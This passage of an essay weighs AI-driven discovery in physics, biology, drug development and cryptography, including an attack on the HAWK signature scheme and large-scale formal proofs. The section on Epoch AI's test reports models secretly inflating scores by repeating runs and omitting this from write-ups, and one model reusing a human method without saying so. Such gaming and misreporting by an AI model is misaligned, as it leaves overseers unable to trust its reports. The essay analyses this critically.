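3. There are now 3n + 1 stretches of path in which to put the mirrors, and a stretch can hold more than one. That gives (3n + m)! / ((3n)! m!) possibilities.

Multiplying these numbers for one splitter and two mirrors gives 2 × 1 × 10 = 20 arrangements. Adding up every mix of splitters and mirrors gives 225 arrangements of three elements, 59,759 of five, and about 1.4 trillion of ten. Looking at all the ten-element arrangements, at one per second, would take more than 40,000 years. Each arrangement also has distances, reflectivities and laser powers to adjust.

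Krenn and colleagues simulated a grid of beam splitters with mirrors on every side and made each mirror's transparency adjustable. A fully transparent mirror has no effect, so the program can remove a mirror by gradually raising its transparency. This lets the program search for a layout by tuning a few hundred numbers and calculating which small changes would help, instead of going through the arrangements one by one.

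Their program, Urania, started from thousands of random settings, improved many in parallel, and deleted parts that made no difference. It used about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or 170 years on a single core. It found more than 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a human design for a next-generation detector, even after the physicists had tuned Voyager for each purpose.

| What the detector would look for | Frequencies (Hz) | Largest gain in sensitivity over tuned Voyager |
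|---|---|---|
| Signals of many kinds | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of the earliest black holes | 10–30 | 2.2 times |
| Exploding stars | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times |
| The aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times |

These are the gains at the best frequency. The average gain for neutron-star mergers is a factor of 4.1. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect mergers 4.1 times as far away in every direction, so it covers about 69 times the volume of space and should detect about 69 times as many events.

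The predictions do not yet include some effects that would disturb a real detector. *Generative Optical Design*, a page from the group behind the work, Caltech Experimental Gravity, lists swaying mirror suspensions and parts drifting out of alignment among them. It also says that nobody has built any of the designs. A small prototype at Caltech could test the main physics of one.

At first nobody could make sense of the AI's designs. Rana Adhikari, who had led the team that optimised LIGO's design, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that they looked alien and lacked symmetry and beauty. Even after the physicists simplified one design, they needed months to work out why it was good. In that design, the light passes through an extra three-kilometre loop before it is measured.

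The loop helps because random fluctuations in the light both push on the mirrors and blur the measurement. Since both disturbances have the same source, reading out the right mixture of the light's strength and timing cancels part of the push. The right mixture depends on the frequency, so the loop shifts the light at each frequency by a different amount, which lets a single measurement suit many frequencies.

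Physicists in Russia had worked out theory of this kind decades earlier, but nobody had tried it in a detector. The Caltech page's description of the designs as containing "entirely new physics ideas" is therefore too strong for this one. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the program's insights. The gains in the table are much larger, but they are for whole new layouts at their best frequencies, whereas his estimate is for the existing machine.

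Krenn and colleagues explain three designs in detail. Most of the designs they examined send light into the arms from the far ends. In the general-purpose design this takes two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. The design for neutron-star mergers is the least intuitive, and the physicists gave up half its sensitivity for a version simple enough to present. Many of the tricks in the other designs are still completely alien to the researchers, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*. Since the simulator contains only known physics, people could probably understand these designs too if they spent a few months on each.

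Newer work mostly makes the search faster or broader. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) replaces the slow simulator with a neural network that imitates it. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) adds discrete choices, such as which material to use, and optimises the detectors together with the software that analyses their data.

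General-purpose models are now used for this work too. In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite the search procedure itself. The models could use a simulator and a library of 15,409 earlier designs. On eight layouts new to the system, the average error score was 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best standard method given the same time.

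In this case people can read everything the models contributed. The new procedure tries 64 old designs as starting points and keeps eight: the four that score best and the four that differ most from the rest. After improving these for three minutes, it keeps two, and later one. The final stage uses a common optimisation method with a shorter memory and with steps that shrink to 29% of full size halfway through and 5% by the end. A good engineer could have thought of any of this. A simpler variant that kept the common method unchanged did better on one layout and came within 8% on three others, so much of the gain probably comes from good starting points.

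### What an unexplained device costs

Engineers don't need to understand a part if they can test it under all its operating conditions. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that an evolutionary program had designed. The antennas looked like bent paper clips, but engineers could measure their signal in every direction in ground tests. A phone maker can likewise test a pixelated amplifier by measuring its input and output.

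Machine-designed devices can fail in conditions that nobody tested. Thompson's circuit failed outside the range of temperatures in which it had evolved, and nobody could have predicted where without trying it. When Krenn and colleagues calculated sensitivity at fewer than about 100 frequencies, Urania produced detectors that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies and useless in between. Using more frequencies fixed this. The simplified designs then had far too much noise from heat, which the search had not taken into account, so the physicists had to optimise them again with longer distances between some of the mirrors.

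A search can also look for robust designs if people include robustness in the score. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* says that the machine-designed devices keep working well despite small variations in manufacturing. The detectors are less consistently robust. According to the Caltech group's analysis, some beam splitters must be accurate to about 0.1%, while others can be off by 10% without much effect.

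Repair is a minor issue for chips, which people replace, but it matters much more for a detector, which has to run for decades and which its operators constantly adjust. Retuning can correct many errors in the new designs, but an operator who does not know what a mirror is for will find it hard to work out why the signal has faded. An amplifier that falls short in its first version poses a similar problem. The designer would know which piece of metal to lengthen in a familiar layout, but may have to run the whole search again for a pixelated one.

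Certification is probably an intermediate case. The Component Club's *AI Designs Chip And It Works, But Should We Use It?* (2025) lists self-driving vehicles and connected medical devices among the uses of radio chips. Regulators of such products often want more than a good test result. Under DO-254, a standard for aircraft electronics, makers are expected to trace a design back to its requirements, which is difficult if no part of the layout has a separate function.

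Understanding a machine-made design matters most when the design is slow and expensive to test. A company can make a batch of chips and throw away the bad ones. But LIGO took more than twenty years from the start of construction to its first detection, and nobody will spend that long on a layout just because a program gave it a high score. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn argue that physicists will need new tools to interpret such designs before they can use them.

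Understanding also lets people reuse an idea. Krenn told Scientific American that once he worked out what an earlier program of his had done in an optics experiment, he could generalise the solution at once. A later program proposed a new way to entangle particles of light that had never met. Krenn was at first convinced that it must be wrong, but his group analysed it mathematically and found that it should work. Quanta Magazine reports that a team in Nanjing built the experiment in December 2024 and that it worked.

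### Fast search or real insight

A sceptic can say that none of this is discovery in the sense that matters, because people chose the parts, wrote the simulator and decided what counted as a good result, while a computer tried combinations very quickly. Krenn and colleagues largely agree that the method depends on such groundwork, listing as requirements a huge space of possibilities, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined goal. Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum optics expert at the University of Toronto who admires the detector work, told Quanta Magazine that AI had yet to invent new concepts.

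Thompson's circuit is a partial exception because his search ran on a real chip instead of a simulator. The search could therefore use effects that the chip's designers had deliberately left out of their model of how the chip works. The circuit was so fragile because it depended on those effects.

The sceptic's description is mostly accurate, but it does not answer the objection to a pause, which depends only on people being slow to find the designs themselves. People also chose the rules of chess, and that does not help them beat AlphaZero. Steinberg points out that thousands of people had thought hard about LIGO for forty years, so anything new from the program is something they all missed. This is a fair point, though most of them were trying to get one particular machine to work and were not free to consider every other layout. Steinberg's point also assumes that the new designs will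 perform as predicted.

None of these systems was anywhere near a superintelligence. Thompson's search ran on an ordinary desktop computer in the 1990s, and Urania can design only interferometers. Superhuman results in engineering have so far come mainly from specialist programs, which many proposed pauses would not restrict, and the general-purpose models that improved the detector search were already in use. Specialist programs would be least able to replace more general AI in work for which nobody can write a fast and reliable simulator, which includes most of medicine.

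## An enzyme, designed proteins and the pace of experiments

Sceptics about superhuman discovery have their best case in biology. Some of AI's announced discoveries there were smaller than they sounded, and even a brilliant AI might spend most of its time waiting for experiments. A computer can check a proof and a simulator can test most circuit designs, but biologists usually have to grow cells or treat patients and then wait for the results.

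### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the system to CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as an odd repeating stretch of bacterial DNA. Between the repeats, bacteria store snippets of DNA from viruses that have attacked them. Copies of the snippets guide an enzyme that cuts up the same virus if it returns. People later turned this defence into a tool for editing genes.

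Anthropic searched for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an ordinary program sorts sequences by features listed in advance, so it misses oddities that are not on the list. Human experts can spot these oddities, but there are billions of sequences to look through. So Yoon and colleagues gave the experts' job to Claude.

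1. About 950 agents spent 21 hours examining the DNA around reverse transcriptase genes, drawing on a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins.
2. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).
3. In one family, Claude looked directly at the DNA and noticed unusual repeats.
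4. Human scientists read the agents' reports and directed further analysis, for which Claude wrote and ran the code. People did all the laboratory work.

The agents processed about 216 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. One person would need more than five working years to read that much ordinary English.

The system Claude noticed has three parts: an enzyme called a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and a row of repeating units about 200 DNA letters long. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude appears to be the first to notice the other two parts. The repeats are highly active when the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, which suggests that RNA copies of them may guide the enzyme, somewhat as in CRISPR.

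But nobody knew what the system did. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the technical report does not even show that the enzyme is active.

### Had people already found it?

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to Bot Mutiny, the team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published nothing about them, but its members regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it.

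In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN's Katie Hunt (2026) reports that Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to those conversations. Mestre stopped using Claude anyway, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

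No public evidence shows that Claude learned of the system from the Copenhagen team. The records of the agents' sessions support Anthropic's account, since they show Claude picking out the repeats directly from the DNA. But they aren't conclusive, because a model can use something it remembers without mentioning it, as GPT-6 Astra did in a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October.

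Whichever account is right, people were able to find this system, and some apparently had. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many researchers know about such systems. So the finding is a poor example of something only AI could discover. It is a better example of speed, since Claude's search took less than a day, but comparing that with the Copenhagen team's four years overstates Claude's advantage. The team presumably spent much of that time trying to learn what the enzymes do, which Claude had not done either.

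A biologist argued that that is the harder part, in a viral post endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly. The history of CRISPR supports this. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues reported the CRISPR repeats in 1987. Biologists did not show that the repeats belong to an immune system until 2007, and they turned that system into a programmable cutting tool in 2012. The first CRISPR medicine was approved in 2023, 36 years after the repeats were reported. If Claude's find took as long, it would produce a medicine in 2062.

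The finding may also lead to nothing, since most odd stretches of DNA never become tools. Feng Zhang, who helped develop CRISPR for gene editing, read Anthropic's draft and called the finding "genuinely intriguing", which seems about right.

### Proteins from a general-purpose model

The protein designs OpenAI announced on 24 November were tested in the laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen spot on another protein, and many medicines work by attaching to a protein and blocking it. Specialist models have designed binders for several years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that general-purpose models can now do part of this work with reasoning and code.

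Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, and 羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, a Taiwanese news report, describe the main experiment:

1. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five human proteins and marked where a binder should attach.
2. GPT-6.2 wrote code to design small proteins of a suitable shape.
3. A specialist model, SolubleMPNN, chose the amino acids for each shape.
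4. Two more specialist models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, helped to select the most promising candidates.
5. OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, made 322 of the proteins and tested whether they attached to their targets.

Of the 322, 35 showed signs of binding, or 10.9%.

| Target | Its role in the body | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | Promotes inflammation | 18 |
| VEGF-A | Makes blood vessels grow | 8 |
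| PD-L1 | Helps some tumours to evade the immune system | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | Receives a growth signal for immune cells | 3 |
| TrkA | Receives a growth signal for nerves, and affects pain | 1 |

The specialist model RFdiffusion did better in its original 2023 paper, where 19% of designs bound, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two experiments used different sets of targets, so the rates are only roughly comparable. But both sets included PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA, and only nine of GPT-6.2's 35 hits were against those three.

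GPT-6.2 did better when it started from an existing shape and only had to choose the amino acids. Of its designs, 75 of 88 bound to a target called MDM2, but only eight of 59 bound to PD-1. General-purpose models remain far behind specialized ones such as ESMFold2 at predicting a protein's shape from its amino acids alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 and ESMFold2 averaged 0.93.

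People already had better tools for most of this work, so these results don't extend what people can design. GPT-6.2 mainly adds convenience, since a biologist can describe the protein in plain language. But OpenAI's models may soon catch up with those tools. On a computer benchmark for building a protein around a required piece, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's.

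A general-purpose model can also run specialist ones. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving two Claude models 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of processor time, enough to run about 260 high-end chips for the full period. Claude chose where to attach each binder, ran existing design programs and screened the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude beat human experts on some targets, and that protein engineers used to need months per target to design a binder from scratch.

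A hit rate of one in nine is good enough for this purpose, because a laboratory can make hundreds of small proteins at once and discard the failures. But binding is an early step in developing a medicine. OpenAI has not published how tightly its proteins bind or whether they are toxic, and it has yet to test whether binding does anything useful, such as killing a cancer cell.

### Inventing a training method

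People who expect AI to overcome such limits often expect it to do so by improving itself. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested one part of that idea, whether a model could invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper it had never seen.

The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

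Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently because Sol copied earlier methods it knew. The method also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the rules of the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If chance typically shifts a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about a point and a half above average. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Sol did not mention the extra runs in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

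Before Epoch AI had finished, newer models came out that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the paper's result, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the full text. So these models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one.

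The test is harsher than it looks because a published method is one of the attempts that worked. Many researchers with the same time and computers would also have failed to match it, and Epoch AI had no ordinary human team for comparison. It also tested only one invention, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of AI research.

Even so, later evidence suggests that the problems go beyond this one task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on real tasks from Epoch's own work. But a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The two findings are compatible, because a model can improve quickly and still need somebody to check its work.

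### Why experiments may set the pace

Even if all these weaknesses disappeared within a year, Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect slow progress. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing a method from turning it into products, and from people adopting those products and reorganising their work. Faster invention does little to speed up the later steps. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings and retrain their workers.

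Medicine is slower still, because mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a program from Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in an independent check it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

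Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to research in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). Scientists publish hundreds of times as many papers a year as they did in 1900, but by most measures science has not sped up to match. Narayanan and Kapoor compare writing papers faster to adding lanes to a road when the delay is at the toll booth. They also worry that good predictions can hide a bad theory. Astronomers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth could predict the planets' positions fairly well by adding more circles to their model of the orbits, and a machine that added circles faster would not have corrected the mistake.

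Missing or hard-to-use data can also hold AI back. Anthropic's *agents in biology* describes a test in which several AI agents had to collect sequences from a public virus database. Even the strongest models were not reliable enough to build a dataset that scientists could use. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once researchers gave the agents an ordinary program for fetching the data, which was a simpler fix than making the models more intelligent.

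The weakness of this argument is that past delays don't show how short a delay could be. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after receiving the virus's genetic sequence. Testing and manufacturing took another eleven months, more than a hundred times as long, as Narayanan and Kapoor can point out. But vaccines normally take many years, and governments and companies shortened the wait by paying for factories in advance and overlapping the trials.

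### Amodei's forecast for biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei accepts that experiments are slow because cells and animals grow at their own speed, that data are often missing, and that regulations take time. He still expects AI to produce in five to ten years the progress that human biologists would have made in fifty to a hundred. The period begins when AI is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. Without the limits he lists, he would expect far more than a tenfold speed-up.

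He mainly argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He guesses that scientists make about one of these a year, and says they are often new ways to measure or change living things, such as CRISPR. Small groups of talented people made many of them, and could often have done so much earlier. He therefore thinks that more intelligence could make such discoveries ten times as frequent, and that each one would speed up the experiments that follow.

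Amodei cites the 25 years between the discovery of CRISPR's repeats and the gene-editing tool as a delay that more talent could have shortened. More talent probably would have saved some of that time. But biologists learned that the snippets of DNA between the repeats came from viruses by comparing them with viral DNA, and for much of that time few viral sequences were available, so a genius in 1990 could have guessed where the snippets came from but would have had trouble proving it.

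The new enzyme system is a small test of Amodei's view. If Claude and Anthropic's biologists discover what it does within months, they will have worked much faster than biologists did with CRISPR. If they are still working on it in 2030, experiments will probably have been the main obstacle.

Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose 10% of patients with some disease die within a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a drug that lowers this to 8%, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group. For a drug that lowers it to 2%, they need about 135.

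But both trials last at least a year, because the deaths they count take that long to happen. Testing a drug's safety also requires a minimum number of participants. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a certain side effect, researchers can be only 95% confident that the side effect occurs in fewer than one person in a thousand. Greater intelligence wouldn't change that calculation, although an AI that understood the body well enough might give people other reasons to trust the drug.

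### A ten-year drug without the search

Suppose developing a drug takes ten years and AI removes only the search for the molecule. The time saved depends on how long each stage lasts. Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly gave typical figures in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). Their total is 13.5 years, so the third column of the table scales every stage down in proportion to give a total of ten.

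| Stage | Estimate (years) | Scaled to ten years | With no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Three phases of human trials | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 13.5 | 10 | 6.7 |

This saves about three years and four months, so the drug arrives one and a half times as fast, well short of ten times.

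Rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, followed a similar course. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and molecule, and said this took 18 months. More than four years later, the company published encouraging results from 71 patients, but it still needed a larger trial to show that the drug works.

The example leaves out two ways in which AI could save more time. First, AI could speed up the search for what causes a disease, which can take decades. Paul and colleagues start counting only after somebody has chosen a target in the body. Second, AI could help researchers pick drugs that are less likely to fail. On Paul and colleagues' figures, only about 12% of drugs that enter human trials reach patients, and drugs fail most often in the second phase, which tests whether they work.

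A failure at the end of that phase comes about seven years into the ten-year schedule. If researchers fail twice this way, starting again each time, and then succeed, patients wait 24 years. Without the search stage, they would wait 14. If an AI could also choose a drug that works the first time, they would wait less than seven. Predicting which drugs will fail would therefore save more time than finding candidates quickly, but it requires knowledge of human biology that may come only from trials.

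Long trials also don't rule out Amodei's forecast, because many drugs can go through them at once. Suppose AI immediately started finding ten times as many good candidates. The number of new drugs reaching patients each year would stay the same for 6.7 years, while drugs already in testing came through, and would then rise tenfold. Over ten years, patients would get about 40 years' worth of new drugs. That is close to the lower end of Amodei's forecast for ten years, but after five years patients would have no more new drugs than they would have had anyway.

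Such growth would also need many more trials, unless far fewer drugs failed. Joseph Unger and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 7% of American cancer patients join treatment trials. Ten times as many trials of the same size would need about 70% to join. Health services could recruit more patients with or without better AI, so some of the benefit people expect from AI depends on hospitals and regulators.

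Any delay in curing disease matters to Amodei's case for pacing and to Bostrom's calculation, which counts on AI to extend life. How long a pause would delay a drug depends on the drug. Suppose the pause postpones an AI that could find it instantly. If chemists could find the drug themselves in 3.3 years, even a permanent pause would delay it by no more than 3.3 years. If they would need forty years, a ten-year pause would delay it by the full ten, however long the trials afterwards took. Both figures would be smaller if existing models could help with the search.

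Like the first drug, the enzyme system and the protein binders are things people could find without more advanced AI. Nobody has yet named a medicine that only more advanced AI could find, but we couldn't expect anyone to if finding one takes a better mind than ours.

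## The attack on the HAWK signature scheme

A new attack on a cryptographic scheme can take effect as soon as someone runs it, whereas a new drug needs years of trials. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US government was considering as a standard. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so its designers could withdraw it. If banks and software companies had already adopted it, they would have had to replace it quickly, before anyone improved the attack.

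### Digital signatures and quantum computers

When a phone downloads an update, it checks a digital signature to make sure the update came from the manufacturer. The manufacturer makes the signature with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but making a valid signature requires the private key.

RSA, an older scheme that is still common, works like this with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the manufacturer raises it to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check the signature, the phone raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. A forger who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can easily work out the private key. Real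 keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

A large enough quantum computer could break the signature schemes in common use today, using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built one that large, but changing signature schemes takes years, and a car sold today may still be checking signatures on its software updates in twenty years. NIST, the US agency that sets these standards, has therefore already selected some quantum-resistant schemes. Two of them depend on standard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, so one mathematical breakthrough could weaken both. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) describes the search for further schemes as insurance against such a breakthrough.

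HAWK was one of nine signature schemes that NIST advanced to the third round in May, after 18 months of evaluation (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). It also relies on lattices, but in a different way. NIST had warned that people needed to better understand HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions", according to a message quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). So the reviewers already knew roughly where a weakness might be.

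### Sixty hours of work

HAWK's designers disguise a very orderly lattice with a transformation. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that the scheme is secure only if it is hard to tell that two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways.

The attack uses a symmetry, a way of moving a lattice so that it lands exactly on itself. A half turn does this to any regular grid of dots on paper, so it reveals nothing about the grid. A quarter turn does it only if the grid is made of squares, so finding that a quarter turn works reveals that the grid is square. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), earlier researchers had proved that an unusual symmetry would make an attack on HAWK possible if somebody could find it efficiently. They had not settled whether anybody could,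 and Claude then found such a symmetry.

The Anthropic researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. He or she mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of Claude read the literature, did the mathematics and ran experiments. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

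Cryptographers had thought that breaking HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a challenge, would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. Claude's attack takes about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. At a billion steps a second, it would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. The actual attack takes a few hours because its steps run more slowly.

The larger versions meant for everyday use remain impractical to attack, because the work still grows exponentially with the size of the key. But the attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength, so the designers would have had to double the keys to compensate. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that the whole purpose of HAWK was to be more efficient than its rivals, and larger keys would have removed most of that advantage.

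Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after publication. The team had known about the attack for weeks, so it had much longer than 17 hours to consider withdrawing.

### How close people were

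Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles, two cryptographers in the Netherlands, had already made progress towards the same attack, and van Gent thinks they were one modest step short. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Leiden University says a person reached similar results later the same week. That would be less impressive if the person already knew Claude had succeeded, because it is easier to find something once you know it is there.

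People have also found flaws late in the process without AI, including much worse ones. SIKE, another candidate in NIST's earlier competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Green says that Claude's attack on HAWK applied tools that everyone in the field knew, but more thoroughly, and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

People could have found the attack without AI, and they can understand it. The discovery is still impressive because experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finishing the last step, and then a non-specialist finished it with Claude in 60 hours. A pause that began before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview would have delayed the discovery, but probably not for long, given how close van Gent and Pulles were. A later pause would normally have left the model running.

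### One ability, two uses

The researcher was not a specialist, which matters for security because governments can already hire people who understand lattices, while most criminals can't, but some could raise $100,000. Green thinks AI has a lot of room to make progress against public-key schemes, which include digital signatures, because they rest on a handful of mathematical problems that too few people have studied. He also thinks the timing is lucky, because the world is only now choosing replacements, and it is much easier to reject a bad scheme now than to remove it from a billion devices later.

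Software flaws raise the same issue, and attackers can often use them immediately. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic decided the model was too dangerous to release and gave only about 50 organisations access. But Anthropic has also used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws to fix, and says that Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access, included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release.

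An attacker and a defender look for the same flaws. The outcome depends on who finds them first and how quickly the owner can fix them. A fix might take days for a browser and years for a chip inside a car. The attacker could also be an AI, since a capable AI doesn't necessarily have good goals.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Patching flaws one at a time leaves defenders at a disadvantage, since an attacker needs only one that they missed. A formal proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, but until recently this took too much work for nearly everyone. The seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

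In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how it worked:

1. The developers of each library already had short test programs that pass random data to it and watch for crashes.
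2. A program compiled the library and one of these tests into machine code. It then generated a precise statement that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the code finishes normally without a crash or a memory error.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement, and Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, accepted or rejected it.
4. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and then had to prove the statement for the patched version.

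This covered 239 test programs and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all, but a proof covers every one.

The proofs come to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Nobody needs to read them, because if the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs one of the best uses of language models.

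A patch can stop a program from crashing by removing what the program was supposed to do. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, logged every one and audited them, instead of relying on Claude's good intentions.

The proofs also cover less than the phrase "verified library" suggests. Lim and colleagues give the example of an invented library that reads a file in pieces. It tracks its position in the file, but limits each read to the length of the whole file instead of the part that is left. Suppose the file is 64 bytes long and a program requests 40 bytes twice. The second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end, into memory it should not access. If the test program reads only once, Claude can correctly prove that the program never crashes, even though the library still contains the bug.

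Lim and colleagues propose test programs that cover every legitimate way of using a library, and have released them for 29 libraries. Proving these will be harder, because a program can call a library any number of times and in many orders.

### How much a discovery depends on trust

These cases show more exactly why alignment matters. Although some discoveries are useful no matter what produced them, others are useful only if the AI that produced them was trying to help.

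| What the AI produces | How people can check it | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof, or an attack on a code that people can run | A computer checks it, often within hours | The checker and the exact statement |
| A drug, a circuit or an antenna | Trials and measurements | That the tests cover the conditions that matter |
| A national plan, long-term advice or a very large design | Nobody can check all of it | The AI's goals and judgement |

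Even a deceptive AI could produce a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians could safely use the theorem after checking the proof. Anyone can likewise check the attack on HAWK by running the code on the challenge version and seeing whether it recovers the key.

Some attacks are harder to check. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, in a weakened form that has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the old one but would still take about 2⁸⁹ operations. At a billion operations a second, it would run for longer than the age of the universe, so nobody can test it by running it. The model found the attack in a week, and two people at Anthropic then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was right.

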